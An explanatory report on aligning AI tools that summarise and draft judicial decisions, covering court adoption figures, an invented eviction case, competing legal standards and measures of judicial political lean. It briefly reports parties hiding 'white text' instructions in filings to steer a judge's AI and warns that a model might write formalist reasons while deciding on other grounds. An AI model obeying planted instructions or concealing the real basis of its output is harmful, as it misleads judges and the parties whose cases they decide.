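# Value Alignment of AI Systems That Draft or Assist Judicial Decisions

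## How judges use AI and where values enter a draft

Judicial-assistance AI is software that summarises, researches, recommends or drafts for a judge who remains responsible for the decision. Most recent tools run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text on request. Courts in the United States, Britain and Brazil use them in live cases, mainly to handle long files and heavy caseloads.

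Some legal questions have a single right answer, such as whether an appeal arrived before the deadline. Others turn on a word such as "reasonable" or "material", and competent judges applying the same law could reach different results. Cases of this second kind are called open cases. Software that helps write the ruling in an open case can influence the outcome. If it pushes many open cases in the same direction, it has a lean, a systematic tendency to favour one kind of party, outcome or reading of the law. For a court, value alignment means choosing the values the software should follow and checking whether it follows them. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) uses "alignment" more loosely, for any process that brings an AI system into line with an organisation's goals or with ethical principles.

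### From the case file to the signature

A contested case reaches the judge as a file containing the claim and the defence, exhibits, witness statements, the parties' written arguments (briefs) and perhaps a hearing transcript. Someone, often a law clerk (a junior lawyer who works for the judge), summarizes the file. The clerk or the judge then looks for the statute that applies and for precedents, which are earlier decisions that bind or guide the court. The next step is a draft decision with findings of fact, a statement of the law and reasons for the outcome. The judge revises and signs the draft, which then becomes an order that people must obey.

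Software can now contribute to every step before a judge signs a decision, and can even help create the case file. The Justice AI Unit, which works on AI for the British justice system, describes pilots of a transcription tool that turns hearings into structured case notes, including hearings in the chamber that decides asylum appeals.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, describes testing the later steps on the record of a case he had presided over. The case, a challenge to a state election law, had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He loaded the record into Merlin, a commercial document-search product with a language model attached, and asked for a summary of how curbside voting works. Within seconds, Merlin produced a summary that drew on several witnesses and linked to the relevant transcript pages.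 An intern's summary, based on one witness's testimony from one day, took far longer but was more focused. Rodriguez thought the intern's summary was better for pasting into a ruling, while Merlin's was a good way to find the evidence.

Publishers of legal databases such as Westlaw sell AI research assistants that find cases and summarise what they decided. Drafting is harder, and Rodriguez tried it only after he had published his own ruling. He first asked for a full opinion on one free-speech claim and got twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and even parties who had left the case. Merlin was then using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so that failure is weak evidence about present tools.

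In his second request, Rodriguez dropped the legal conclusions, set out the findings he wanted under detailed headings, and received ten pages of specific, accurate examples. Under one heading he asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and under another for examples of confusion about its meaning. He did not ask for evidence that canvassers had understood the law or carried on as before. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the request. He had already decided the case, so this did no harm, but a judge who sent the same request before deciding would have received a well-documented account of only one side.

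The judge is supposed to catch such things before signing, but may accept the software's advice without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Rodriguez also warns that a judge may become "anchored" to the software's answer. This danger is slightly different, since a first answer can influence even a careful reader who checks it.

Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, has described how he used AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal dispute over which documents the tax authority had to hand over. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with it, and he chose a case with no hearing and no witnesses whose honesty he had to assess. He wrote that he alone weighed the arguments. The decision does not reproduce the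 summaries or the prompts, so an outside reader has to rely on his statement that the summaries were accurate.

### How a language model is built and deployed

A developer begins by training the model on an enormous quantity of text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely, and repeats this step until the model can continue almost any text fluently. The English guidance explains that a chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. It also warns that the models' "view" of the law is often based heavily on American and historic law. An English judge who asks about housing law, for example, could receive a fluent answer shaped by the law of Ohio.

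After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the later stage, shapes how it answers. Developers supply example answers for the model to imitate. Then people, or other models following written criteria, rate alternative answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Each rating reflects an opinion about what a good answer is. Raters who prefer caution will produce a more cautious model, and raters who like answers sympathetic to the weaker party may produce one that shows that sympathy in situations nobody thought to test. Developers also use post-training to reduce bias learned from the training text, but guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes errors and biases from the training data as inevitable in the output, "perhaps mitigated" by alignment. A court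 that licenses a finished product rarely sees the examples or the ratings.

Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software sends with every request and that the user often cannot see. It may set the tone, length and layout of a draft, or limit the answer to the documents supplied. It may also include an instruction such as "recommend refusal where the applicant has not proved every element", which sounds routine but determines what the draft recommends in close cases.

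Most legal tools add retrieval. As Rodriguez describes it, the software searches a chosen collection for the passages most relevant to the request, then gives them to the model along with the request, and the model writes an "open-book" answer. This makes invented sources less common and gives the user something to check, but a passage the search misses has no effect on the answer. In the election case, Rodriguez's tool applied the plaintiffs' proposed legal test, and he suspects that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He had applied the same test himself, and he did not rerun the request with equal numbers of briefs, but such an effect is plausible. A party can also try to influence the tool deliberately. The English guidance tells judges to watch for "white text", which is instructions hidden in a document in lettering that a computer can read but a person cannot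 see.

Risk scores are older and much simpler than language models. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, usually to miss a court date or be arrested again, and judges consult it on bail and sentencing. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use at bail hearings, adds up points for nine facts, such as the person's age at arrest and earlier failures to appear. The same facts always give the same score, and anyone with the formula can recompute it. Values enter when people choose which event to predict and which score counts as high. A language model takes in the whole file and returns prose. Its answer may change from one run to the next, and no short formula connects the file to the answer. Statisticians can compare a risk score with what people later did, but no later event shows whether a draft was right to call a defect in a notice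 "material".

### How many judges use these tools

The best figures come from a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The team knows of no earlier survey of judges' AI use based on a random sample of the federal bench, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The researchers listed 1,738 active judges in four groups (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals), drew about 29% of each group at random and wrote to the 502 selected. Of these, 112 (22.3%) replied.

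| What the judges reported about their own work | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Any use of a listed AI tool | 61.6% |
| Weekly or daily use | 22.4% |
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |

The bottom rows represent very few judges. About 110 answered the question on tasks, so 1.8% is two judges and 4.5% is five. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of plus or minus nine percentage points for the whole sample and advise readers to treat the six replies from appeals judges as anecdotal.

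That margin accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled, not for the possibility that the 390 who did not reply differ from those who did. Sixty-nine judges reported some use of AI, so the share in the full sample is about 14% if none of the nonrespondents uses it and about 91% if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but the low response rate leaves a wide range between them, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether nonresponse makes the reported share too high or too low. The answers were also slightly inconsistent. Fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them every week, then said that they do not use AI in their work.

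Judges may also know less about AI use in their own offices than they think. They reported more AI-assisted research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and several wrote that they did not know how their clerks used AI. About a quarter had no official policy on it. A clerk's summary or research memo can shape a ruling even if the judge writes every sentence, so the 1.8% figure for drafting is a poor measure of how often a model's output affects an American decision.

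Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, launched a drafting tool called STJ Logos in February 2025, built by its own staff. By June 2026, according to the court's management report, chambers had drafted 261,117 decisions using the tool's main features. The count does not show how much of the wording came from the software. Chambers that used it for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, but the court gives no matching figure for chambers that used it less.

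Each chamber can write its own standing commands for STJ Logos, and the court encourages chambers to share them. Sharing spreads commands that save time, but it also spreads any that presume an outcome. Chambers are also gaining a choice over which documents the system uses. The December 2025 minutes of the court's technology committee record the presentation of a customised knowledge base for chambers, which one of the judges expected to standardise drafts and reduce inconsistencies (STJ, 2025).

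England and Wales have moved more cautiously, with a general-purpose product. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) introduced a private version of Copilot Chat, the tool that McNall used, on judges' own devices. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, have official approval to use a restricted Copilot when they prepare hearings and write decisions. The courts service, HMCTS (2026), lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation among the uses it is exploring, and promises that AI will not replace judicial decisions.

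### One eviction notice, four choices

An invented case shows how values get into a draft. A tenant owes $1,800 in rent. Her landlord serves a notice that she must pay $1,950 or leave, having added a $150 late fee that the law does not allow him to include. She pays nothing, and he sues to evict her. She argues that the notice was defective. The statute requires the court to dismiss the claim if the defect was "material", but does not define the word.

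The file also shows that the tenant telephoned the landlord's office twice to find out the right sum, and nobody called back. She had also fallen behind in each of the two previous years. Earlier courts have split on when a defect is material, and none of their decisions binds this court. Some treat a defect as material only if it misled or harmed the tenant. Others treat any overstated sum as material, reasoning that a tenant must know exactly what payment will save her home. The case is therefore open, and a competent judge could write either of the drafts below. Every statement in both is true.

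| Choice | Draft that favours the landlord | Draft that favours the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Mentions the arrears in earlier years, omits the telephone calls | Mentions the calls, omits the earlier arrears |
| Precedents | Four cases on harm to the tenant, one on exact sums | Four cases on exact sums, one on harm |
| Wording | "The notice overstated the arrears by about 8%." | "The notice demanded money that the tenant did not owe." |
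| Default outcome | Eviction, unless the tenant shows that the defect mattered | Dismissal, unless the landlord shows that it did not |

None of this has to be intentional. A summary must omit some facts, and a model that has learned from many eviction rulings will tend to keep the ones those rulings usually mention. If landlords' lawyers wrote most of the briefs in the collection, a search will return more of the cases they cite. The wording may follow whichever party's document came first in the file. The default may come from a template that a clerk wrote for undefended claims, where it did no harm.

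The default outcome in a draft matters because changing it takes extra work. A judge who receives a finished eviction order must find a reason to depart from it and then rewrite it. When the judge has forty other cases that day, this extra work is enough to explain automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output.

If the draft for the landlord also cited a case that does not exist, that would be a factual error, which is different in kind from everything in the table. Anyone with access to a legal database could check whether the case exists without an opinion on housing policy. Errors like this are common enough to have reached signed rulings. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had just researched. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Tools connected to a legal database invent fewer cases,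 but Jaitley and colleagues note that other mistakes, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided, are harder to eliminate. A reader can still catch those by reading the case.

These checks don't remove a lean toward one side. Removing the invented case and verifying every other citation and figure leaves the draft favouring the landlord as much as before. No one can detect the lean from this one draft either, since a ruling for the landlord may well be right. It shows only across many cases, when drafts keep favouring the same side in cases that could go either way, or when they change with something that shouldn't matter.

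In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) reports an experiment of the second sort, which he ran with David Lillis. They took appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which real judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying quality wrote the arguments for each side, and other models acted as judge. The researchers ran the procedure 24,000 times and assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge moved only by the merits would have agreed with each advocate about half the time. All 20 models and configurations tested as judges favoured the stronger advocate, typically in 58% to 71% of cases. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%.

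The models could produce that pattern without getting any facts wrong. In an eviction court, where the landlord is often the only party with a lawyer, it would favour the landlord. Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, who also hear better arguments from better lawyers, so it is uncertain how much worse this is than the present position. Suttle acknowledges this and adds that results might differ with other kinds of case or other instructions to the model.

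Invented citations get most of the publicity. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who helped found a group that teaches judges about AI, told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* that she worries too much attention to them could distract from bias and access to justice. The usual remedy for invented citations, connecting the drafting tool to a collection of real rulings, doesn't address her concern. A court that does this with eviction rulings will see fewer fake cases, but its drafts will also reflect whatever balance between landlords and tenants those rulings have.

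## Deciding what a court's AI should be faithful to

To check whether its drafting software favours landlords, a court needs a standard to compare the drafts with. Five are plausible: the legal text and binding precedent; the views of the judge who signs; the usual practice of that court's judges; the result a higher court would reach; and even-handedness between the parties, which leaves any open question to the judge. A draft can pass one standard and fail another, so the court has to choose before it audits.

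Legal philosophers have argued over much the same choice for a century. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a judge working from precedents with a language model working from its training data. In some new cases, several answers fit the precedents or training data equally well, so choosing among them requires some other basis.

### The legal text and binding precedent

The argument for this standard is that a trial judge has power over a tenant's home only because she applies statutes passed by legislatures and binding rulings from higher courts. Software that assists her cannot have more authority than she has, so it should follow those statutes and rulings and add nothing of its own.

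In the eviction case, this standard rules out some drafts, such as one that ignores the defect because the tenant has fallen behind on rent before. It does not settle whether the $150 overstatement was "material", which the law does not define.

No legislature can avoid such gaps. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases". A judge can use logic to work out what follows once she has classified the toy car as a vehicle, but not to decide whether to classify it that way. In the penumbra, Hart wrote, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Software that has to produce a complete draft will fill the gap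 somehow, and the draft may present the result as though the statute required it. The first standard therefore gives no guidance in exactly the cases where a lean in the software can affect the outcome.

A judge can also fill the gap without noticing. Hart described judges who take a word's most obvious everyday meaning, or borrow its meaning from another area of law. In everyday speech "material" means roughly "important", and an 8% error sounds small. In insurance law, a false statement typically counts as material if it would have changed the insurer's decision. A judge who borrowed that test would ask whether the correct figure would have changed what this tenant did. Both readings favour the landlord, but the statute requires neither. Hart added that the decisions critics call mechanical are more often deliberate choices in favour of a conservative social aim. A system prompt that tells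 a model to "apply the statute literally" may have the same effect, whether or not its author intended it.

### Whether judges have a choice when the rules run out

Formalism means deciding by legal rules alone. Realism is the view that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own convictions. Some American realists went further. Karl Llewellyn wrote in 1930 that what officials do about disputes is "the law itself", and that rules matter only because they help people predict what officials will do. He later called these "unhappy words" and admitted that law also exists to control officials. Hart agreed with the realists about the penumbra, the cases to which a rule's words don't clearly apply, but denied that every case falls within it. He argued that most words apply plainly to most cases, and that rules could not control courts at all if they didn't. When the rules don't settle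 a case, he thought, a judge makes new law, guided by some view of what the law ought to be.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart that year, doubted that ordinary meaning could settle even the core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but a judge cannot know whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. In the eviction case, a judge following Fuller would ask whether the tenant could still tell from the notice what payment would save her home.

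Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose when no rule settles a case. His best-known example is an 1889 New York case in which a young man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law. Unlike rules, they have weight, so a principle can count towards a result without settling it. In his view, a judge without a decisive rule must still weigh the principles and find the reading of the law that best fits and justifies past decisions, so she has discretion only in the weak sense that this takes judgement.

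In the eviction case, the principle that nobody should lose her home for failing to meet a false demand conflicts with the principle that nobody should escape an honest debt because of a harmless error. If Hart is right, a draft saying that "the law requires eviction" is false, and an honest draft would state that the judge is choosing between two permissible readings. If Dworkin is right, the sentence may be true, but only if the moral argument behind it is sound, so the draft should set out that argument. As Caputo notes, several readings fit precedent even in one of Dworkin's own examples. Judges who accept Dworkin's theory will therefore still disagree, so for an auditor the case is open whether Hart or Dworkin is right.

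### Whether strict rule-following is a virtue

Posner and Saran (2026) argue in *Judge AI* that a model that never departs from the rules may be a worse judge than a person. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, much as law students had, while sympathy influenced federal judges. They reason that experienced judges are better at judging than students, so a model that decides like the students is probably the worse judge. In their view, the model lacks the ability to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. Legislatures cannot foresee every dispute, and on this view judges who bend a statute in unusual cases prevent absurd outcomes and help maintain public confidence.

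The models' resemblance to students is weak evidence that they decide cases worse than judges do. Professionals can be better than students overall and still worse in one respect. The sympathetic defendant in the experiment was a Croat who regretted the war, and the unsympathetic one was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. These facts did not affect the legal question, and it is not obvious that a judge who responded to them was wise. Posner and Saran treat the resemblance as a clue, and they concede that no objective standard shows whose decisions were better.

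Formalists can also point to bail decisions, where New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. In a 2018 study that Posner and Saran discuss, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did, and that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the statute excluded. Posner and Saran answer that few important legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity, and the question of whether a defect is "material" certainly doesn't.

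Another reply is that someone must sometimes depart from a rule, but it should be an accountable person. A judge signs the order and gives reasons, an appeal court can reverse her, and in some places voters can remove her. Posner and Saran largely agree. They would confine machine judging to cases where rules apply mechanically and society accepts their mechanical application, with human judges in ultimate control. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) add that voters are unlikely to tolerate a machine judge they cannot influence through appointments. In their first paper, they also warn that a model that copies human judges too well would decide on realist grounds but write formalist reasons, so its drafts would hide what had produced the result.

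Human judges do this too, which weakens the reply. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. But a party who suspects a judge's motives can at least appeal against a named person who had the authority to decide.

Leaving judges to decide when to depart from a rule works only if they learn of the facts that might justify doing so. A binding precedent might, for example, uphold notices that overstate the sum owed unless the tenant objected in writing. A strictly formalist draft would then order eviction and might not mention that the tenant telephoned twice to ask for the right sum, so the judge might not consider whether the precedent covers such a case. A better tool would follow the rule in the draft and separately list any facts that make the result look harsh or contrary to the rule's purpose.

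An auditor also has to decide what counts as a departure. *Silicon Formalism* repeats an experiment about a car accident in which judges chose between Kansas and Nebraska law. In some versions, the test was which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original experimenters treated the state where both people lived as the correct answer. Posner and Saran think the test allowed other answers, and quote a judge who chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. An auditor who marked that ruling as an error would penalise a choice the law arguably permits.

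### The judge who signs

One argument for having a court's AI draft as the individual judge would is that the law gives her the job of deciding questions it leaves open. The parties are entitled to her judgement, and an assistant's job is to help her exercise it, as a good clerk does by learning how she thinks.

Suppose Judge Adams has dismissed nine of her last ten claims involving overstated notices, while Judge Brown, in the next courtroom, has ordered eviction in nine of ten. If an AI tool is fitted to each judge, each receives drafts that follow her past rulings, and whether a tenant keeps her home depends on which judge hears her case. This was true before the software arrived, but the tool helps preserve the difference, because Judge Brown reads her old view with supporting cases and less often sees the argument that might change her mind. The chambers of Brazil's Superior Court of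 Justice can already create such tools, since they can write their own standing commands for STJ Logos.

Ten cases are also a small sample. If Judge Adams dismissed several of hers because the landlord failed to appear, a model could wrongly attribute those dismissals to her view of notices.

### The usual practice of the court

To avoid this dependence on one judge, the tool should follow the pooled record of the whole court's decisions, which evens out individual quirks. People in similar cases should receive similar outcomes, and on an open question no judge's view outranks those of her colleagues.

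*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) develops this idea for the US federal courts of appeals, whose caseload grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010. Judges in the larger courts can no longer keep up with one another's rulings. Copus proposes using a computer to estimate how often the court has reversed decisions in cases like the one before it, based on features such as the subject, the stage at which the lower court ruled and the text of the briefs. An estimate near 0% or 100% indicates an easy case, and one near 50% indicates that the law has not led the judges to agree.

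A court could use the 50% mark to identify open cases, but with care. An even split can also come from unrecorded differences between cases, and near-unanimous decisions can come from a bias that all the judges share.

A tool that copies past practice also copies its faults. Suppose a court has decided 400 eviction claims with overstated notices. In 80 of them the tenant had a lawyer who raised the defect, and the court dismissed 60. In the other 320 nobody raised it, and the court dismissed 20. Overall, the court dismissed 80 of the 400 claims, or 20%, so a tool that follows the full record will draft an eviction. But the court dismissed 75% of the claims in which a lawyer raised the defect. The lower figure mostly reflects how few tenants had lawyers. An analyst can correct for this only if the court's records show who raised the defect. If judges had been quicker to disbelieve tenants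 from one neighbourhood, the tool could learn that too, and the records might not show it.

### The result a higher court would reach

If an appeal court eventually reverses a trial judge, the wrong party may have possession of a disputed home until then, and both sides pay for the extra proceedings. The trial court could prevent this by reaching the result the appeal court would reach, so the tool should forecast that result and draft accordingly.

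*Predicting, Up and Down*, which includes a survey of nearly 200 sitting US judges, calls this "predicting up", in contrast to predicting what a defendant will do. American federal judges do something similar when they apply state law. They ask what the state's highest court would decide, and sometimes conclude that it would abandon its own precedent.

These forecasts can be fairly accurate. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes, compared with 76% for the leading pool of human forecasters, and 74% of individual votes, compared with their 80%. That court is unusually well suited to forecasting, with nine well-known justices and extensive briefs and oral arguments. A state appeal court that has never ruled on overstated rent notices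 offers much less to learn from. If the tool forecast a 60% chance of dismissal in the eviction case, it would draft a dismissal despite a 40% chance of the opposite result.

Even with better forecasts, a deeper problem would remain. A tool that writes what the higher court already thinks gives that court nothing to learn from. *Precedent and Respect* (2022) reports the legal scholar Michael Dorf's view that information in a well-run judicial hierarchy flows both ways. A trial judge who sees hundreds of evictions, for example, may notice that a sensible-looking rule fails in practice and can say so in her ruling. Stiglitz also warns that relying too heavily on prediction could reduce legal innovation, because the law can adapt through cases that look hopeless today.

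Some decisions do call for a forecast. According to *The Foreshadow Docket*, lower courts need not anticipate changes in the law in their final rulings, but deciding whether to grant a temporary stay, an order that puts a ruling on hold, seems to require a guess. The tenant's chance of winning her appeal matters when she asks to remain in her home during it, but much less when the judge is deciding what "material" means.

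### Even-handedness, with the decision left to the judge

Under the last standard, the tool should present both sides of an open case with equal care and without proposing a result, because the law gives the choice of result to the judge alone. A one-sided draft influences that choice by making one answer easier to adopt.

For the eviction case, it would write a memo rather than an order. The memo would include both lines of precedent, the telephone calls and the earlier arrears, and would state the error both as 8% and as money the tenant did not owe. It could also include a short draft for each outcome, so that neither takes more work to adopt than the other.

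This standard is hard to apply. Giving equal space to a strong argument and a weak one misleads the judge, so somebody must assess their strength. Somebody must also decide whether the earlier arrears are relevant, since they may affect the judge's sympathy without bearing on the notice. And if the landlord has a lawyer and the tenant has none, an accurate summary of the file will contain more arguments for the landlord. Unless the tool looks for arguments the tenant missed, it passes this imbalance on to the judge, but looking for them helps one side.

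### Combining the standards

Binding law comes first in any combination, because no court can let software override a statute on the basis of habit or a forecast. Where the law is settled, the tool can state the rule and draft the result. In open cases, the signing judge's views, the court's practice and the forecast may favour different parties. Judge Brown's own record favours eviction, her colleagues' decisions in contested cases favour dismissal, and the forecast could go either way. Averaging the three would not avoid the conflict, because whoever set the weights would have to decide how much a judge owes to her colleagues and to the higher court.

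They conflict less when the tool reports them than when it drafts from them. In an even-handed memo, the tool can report that the court dismissed 60 of the 80 claims in which a tenant raised the defect, explain why the other 320 are a poor guide, and leave the outcome blank. The figure might still anchor the judge, so the court could withhold it until she has written down a provisional view. Copus proposes something similar for appeals. Once a panel had decided, the court would compare its decision with the historical pattern and send outliers to the other judges for comment.

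The most defensible approach for a tool that drafts trial rulings is to follow binding law on settled questions, treat the parties even-handedly on open ones, and then check the draft against the court's past practice. This saves less time than producing a finished order would. It also depends on sorting the questions correctly, because treating a settled question as open may lead the judge to ignore binding law, and treating an open question as settled may keep her from seeing that she has a choice.

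### Who may choose

A court could agree on a good standard that the wrong people chose. The legislature has the best claim to decide the substance of the law. If it wants small overstatements to be harmless, it can amend the statute after a public debate and say how small. But it cannot settle every open question in advance. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, explained that lawmakers are relatively ignorant of future facts and have not fully settled their own aims.

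The signing judge has authority over the case in front of her, so she must be free to reject the draft. But this doesn't mean she should configure the tool. If every judge does so, the court will end up with software fitted to each judge, regardless of the court's official policy.

Court administrators buy the software, and they can give every judge the same settings and keep a record of changes. But they are responsible for the backlog, so they have a reason to prefer whatever default closes cases fastest. An administrator who wrote a system prompt favouring one side in close cases would in effect be instructing judges how to decide them, which judicial independence exists partly to prevent. The court's judges, acting together and publishing their choice, have a better claim to set the standard, within limits set by the legislature.

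The vendor has the weakest claim to decide what a court's AI should be faithful to, but it makes the first choice. Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train models to follow "formal law" or the "law in action", meaning what judges actually do. A developer that never considers the question still answers it through the examples and ratings it uses in post-training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this freedom to choose to a judge's discretion and warns that unexamined value judgements can become hard to audit or revise once a system is in use.

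A court may not be able to reverse the vendor's choice with a system prompt. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it gave less legalistic reasons for the same verdict. Newer models may respond differently, but the court would have to test them. The court can also require the vendor to disclose what the model was trained to favour and to give notice before replacing the model, since a new version may apply the term "material" differently under the same instructions.

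## Measuring political lean in judges and in models

Judges on the same court differ in cases the law leaves open, and some of the difference follows political lines. Political scientists have measured this for decades, mostly in the United States. Their results show how large a political lean is normal among human judges, and researchers can use their methods to place a language model on the same scale.

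### Party, newspapers and votes

The simplest measure of a judge's politics is the party of the president who appointed her. Anyone with a list of appointments can apply it and will always get the same answer. Its weakness, as *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) explains, is that it treats all of a party's appointees as equally committed to the party's aims. Republican presidents appointed Justices John Paul Stevens and David Souter, for example, but both usually voted with the Supreme Court's liberals.

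Party loyalty also differs from ideology, which is a person's views on policy. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a welfare proposal more by which party had endorsed it than by how generous it was. A judge could likewise respond to which party's government is defending a law, regardless of what the law says.

In 1989 Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover published a measure of US Supreme Court nominees' political lean, based on newspaper editorials written before the nominees joined the Court. Scores run from 0 (every editorial called the nominee conservative) to 1 (every editorial called the nominee liberal). Because the editorials come before the votes, researchers can use the score to explain votes without circular reasoning. But it works better for civil rights than for tax or patents, which editorial writers seldom discuss. It also stays fixed, though a judge's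 views may change over thirty years, and it is rarely available for lower-court judges, whose nominations get few editorials. Researchers in Norway instead asked lawyers qualified to appear before the country's Supreme Court to rate its justices from radical to conservative.

Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn's method, published in 2002, uses each justice's voting record to estimate an ideal point, which is a position on a scale that usually runs from liberal to conservative. Ideal points are more precise than party labels and can move as a justice changes. They are a poor way to explain votes because they are estimated from those same votes. This circularity matters less when the aim is to describe how far apart two judges are, or how far a model is from either.

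### The ideal-point model

The basic version is one line:

P(conservative vote) = Φ(βθ − α)

θ (theta) is the judge's ideal point, and higher values are more conservative. β (beta) is how sharply a case divides judges by ideology, and α (alpha) is how hard it is for anyone to cast the conservative vote in that case. Φ (phi) is the standard bell-curve function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

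Suppose the dispute over the overstated rent notice reaches an appeal court, where a vote for the landlord counts as the conservative one. Let β be 1 and α be 0.5. For a judge whose ideal point is 1.5, the sum is 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so she has an 84% probability of voting for the landlord. Now suppose another tenant files her appeal long after the deadline. Almost every judge would dismiss it, so β is close to zero (0.1) and α is low (−2).

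| Judge's ideal point (θ) | Chance of a vote for the landlord, overstated notice | Chance of a vote for the landlord, late appeal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 97% |
| 0 | 31% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 98% |

Researchers have only the votes, so they use software to estimate the values of θ, α and β that best fit the whole record. A vote for the tenant in the first case is much more informative than a vote to dismiss the late appeal, which provides almost no information, because the judge at −1 is nearly six times as likely as the judge at 1.5 to vote for the tenant. Estimates of ideal points therefore depend mostly on the cases that divide judges, even when those are a small part of the court's work.

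The scale has no natural zero, so a score of zero does not mean that a judge is neutral. A judge's position has meaning only relative to the other judges in the same analysis. Researchers fix the scale's direction, for instance by placing one well-known conservative on the positive side and one well-known liberal on the negative side.

### How far apart human judges are

The partisan division among judges is easiest to see on the US Supreme Court. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) estimated the justices' ideal points, or positions on a liberal-conservative scale, from their votes between 2006 and 2026. The Democratic appointees are all at the liberal end, along with two Republican appointees, Stevens and Souter. The other Republican appointees are to their right. Based on the paper's figures, the typical justice voted with the majority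 of her own party's appointees in about 92% of cases. However, many of those cases were unanimous or nearly so, and in a unanimous case a justice who votes with her own party's appointees also votes with the other party's.

The gap also changes over time. *Estimating Judicial Ideology* (Bonica and Sen, 2021) found that Republican and Democratic appointees to the federal courts have moved further apart, mostly because Republican appointees moved to the right. A language model with fixed answers would look more liberal compared with recent Republican appointees than with those of forty years ago.

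Federal appeals below the Supreme Court usually go to three judges picked more or less at random. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of an appeals court in Washington, argued for years that law, not politics, decides most of these cases. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found differences between Republican and Democratic appointees on subjects such as abortion and sex discrimination, but none in several other controversial areas. They expected little difference in routine cases.

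Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, tested that expectation on about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020. The judges' party helped to predict the outcome in types of case that together make up more than 90% of the total. In six of these types one side looked weaker than the other, such as a prisoner or an immigrant facing the government, or an individual facing an institution. The odds that the weaker side won were 55% higher before three Democratic appointees than before three Republican appointees. If the weaker side won 10% of appeals before the Republican panels, it would win about 15% before the Democratic ones. (Judges who sit together also influence one another, so this is not simply the effect of each judge's own politics.)

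In civil cases between two individuals or two companies, panels with more Democratic appointees were more willing to overturn the lower court, whoever had won there. A political lean can therefore involve how a judge works as well as which party she favours. A test that only labels outcomes liberal or conservative would miss this kind of difference.

Most of these appeals end in a 3–0 vote. Edwards and Wald took this as a sign that politics matters little, but two panels can each be unanimous and reach opposite results, and random assignment lets researchers detect this across many cases. By Cohen's figures, the law and the facts still determine most of the outcome, so knowing the panel improves a forecast but leaves it far from certain.

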